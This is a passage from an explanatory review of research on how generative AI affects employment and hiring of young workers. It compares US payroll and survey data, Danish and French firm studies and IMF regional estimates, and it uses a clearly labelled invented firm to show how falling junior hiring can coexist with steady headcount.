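Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of the criticism about timing. When they control for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so they attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes. A decline starting in 2024 fits the slow spread of AI through firms better than one starting in 2022. However, these within-firm estimates became more sensitive to technical choices in the latest revision.

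Education makes a larger difference than interest rates. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the estimated loss from 18 percentage points to 9. The larger figure is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, because the control then removes part of AI's real effect. The smaller figure is better if graduates had trouble finding work for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates.

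Remote work may also explain some of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Lambert and Schindler, who found that it accounts for much of that effect in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. In the ADP data, it accounts for little. Jobs suited to remote work are often suited to AI too, so different data can easily give different answers.

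### Smaller gaps in national surveys

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the survey, the gap was 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

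The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where exposed occupations were 23 points behind in the payrolls and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, exposed occupations were 7 points behind in the payrolls but almost 25 points ahead in the survey, although a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explains part of the discrepancy. The evidence of a loss is therefore strong for young people in banks, software firms and marketing agencies, but doubtful for those in schools and hospitals.

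Employment can also fall in relative terms while headcount stays about the same. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of US unemployment figures. It compares young people's employment in exposed and other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. It finds a relative loss of roughly 12%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed.

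Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to study people without work. The unemployment rate of recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still did not rise significantly. This is compatible with the ADP results, which concern the kind of work young people do. A graduate who hoped to write marketing copy and now manages a café is employed outside the exposed occupations.

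Two St. Louis Fed publications differ on why young people are struggling in the job market. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that firms are neither hiring nor firing much, which hurts young people because newcomers depend more than anyone on new openings. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in youth unemployment in the bank's district to "AI job demand", though the share of young people with a job also rose there.

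### Employers that use AI and employers that do not

Danish records make it possible to check whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors were the ones using AI, which comparing occupations can't show. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations that include marketing staff, journalists, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to the official register of everyone's monthly pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

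Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar colleagues, but they already did before ChatGPT was released. After the release, their earnings and hours changed no differently from anyone else's, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. This was true even of people who used a chatbot every day or said it saved them more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours either.

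Denmark lost early-career jobs in exposed occupations between late 2022 and the end of 2024, and their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%. The share did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, though the margin of error allows for an extra fall of up to a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged it, their encouragement could account for at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

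Among workers whose employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used one at work anyway. This weakens the comparison, because the study mostly compares more AI use with less. It would also miss an employer that stopped recruiting because it expected AI to do the work later.

Another Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), used later data and reached a less reassuring result. The working paper, from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. Relative to firms that had not adopted AI, their employment was 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff and resulted from less hiring, not layoffs. At these smaller firms, employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The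 study found no effect on wages.

A firm can be 11% below its trend and still be growing. A firm of 50 people that grows by 10% a year should have about 60 after two years. If its growth slows to 5%, it has 55, which is 9% below the trend even though it has added five people. Firms that adopt new technology early are often growing fast, and fast growth rarely lasts, so part of the shortfall may have appeared without AI. Slowing growth would not explain why the exposed occupations fell so much further behind. Humlum and Vestergaard average over workplaces of all sizes, which could hide a shortfall at small firms and may explain much of the conflict between the results.

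American evidence on firms that adopted generative AI is consistent with the central bank's. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the CVs of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at these firms then fell sharply relative to others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment hardly changed. Advertising for such a specialist is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which may be why the effect is larger than in Denmark. Some of the fall may also reflect technology companies that had recruited too many juniors in 2021. Liu and Webber found that firms seeking AI skills did not advertise fewer jobs overall, which is compatible with this result because a firm can replace junior vacancies with senior ones.

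*New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares regions instead of firms. After five years, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6% lower in regions where employers ask for AI skills most than in regions with less demand for them. The underlying research, Jaumotte (2026), *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, finds the loss in occupations where AI can do much of the work and does little to support the worker. The effect is small, about 0.7% a year. The IMF published the research in January 2026, so any five-year period it covers began before ChatGPT, when demand for AI skills mostly meant demand for machine-learning engineers. It is therefore better evidence about older kinds of AI than about language models. Regions with many engineers also differ in other ways, such as having rents that drive clerical work elsewhere.

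Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which found that generative AI was widespread but that managers saw limited effects on employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), finds that the layoffs firms blame on AI are mainly in finance and IT, and warns that some firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs they made for other reasons.

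### How headcount can hold steady while junior hiring falls

The clearest example is from France, where Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist more of the work. Employers were also ending fewer contracts. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In press coverage of the study, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

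An invented firm shows how such results fit together:

| Invented firm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who leave | 150 | 110 |
| People hired | 150 | 110 |
| of whom under 26 | 60 | 35 |
| Staff at the end of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The firm still employs 1,000 people, but it now hires 35 young people instead of 60, a fall of 42%. Part of the fall happens because fewer colleagues leave, so the firm has fewer jobs to fill. If young people had kept their 40% share of hires, the firm would have hired 44 of them, 16 fewer than before. The other 9 places were lost because the firm chose older applicants. Only those 9 could reflect a change in hiring criteria, such as wanting people who can already judge a model's work. The other 16 would be lost in any labour market where people hold on to their jobs, with or without AI.

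*The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and the rest to people losing jobs.

There are also too few young workers to change total employment much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. Even if all the missing jobs had vanished, total employment would be at most 1.2% lower (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), in a sample that grew by 6%. The loss could grow, because firms that hire few juniors now will have fewer experienced staff to promote later.

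### Work that changes inside the same job

Payroll records list job titles and salaries but not tasks. The Danish survey asked about tasks directly and found far more change than the payroll records showed. Among chatbot users, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI where employers had done nothing to promote it, compared with about 17% where employers actively supported it. Roughly two-fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content with AI, a third involved checking its output or its compliance with rules, and a quarter involved fitting the tools into the way people work. Marketing staff described prompting a model for copy and revising the result. Some people had new work because of AI without using it themselves. They included 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because their students had used one.

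Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, so a job can change without any effect on hours. For example, a marketing assistant who moves from drafting copy to checking a model's drafts keeps the same title, hours and salary, so employment records show no change.

Job titles cause a further problem because ADP mainly uses them to assign people to occupations. Titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled the gaps from the same worker's other months where they could. If an agency stops hiring "copywriters" and hires "account coordinators" who also produce copy with AI, the data may show one fewer job in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed occupation, although much of the work is the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often existing workers switch between exposure groups, but that check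 doesn't cover new recruits hired under a different title.

The records also don't include employers' reasons for choosing someone. The closest evidence on AI literacy is from Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, particularly IT support and office work, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Chatbots may have helped them do work they had not trained for, or they may have started using chatbots after the move, since people who are new to a job have more questions. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey did not record when each person started using a chatbot.
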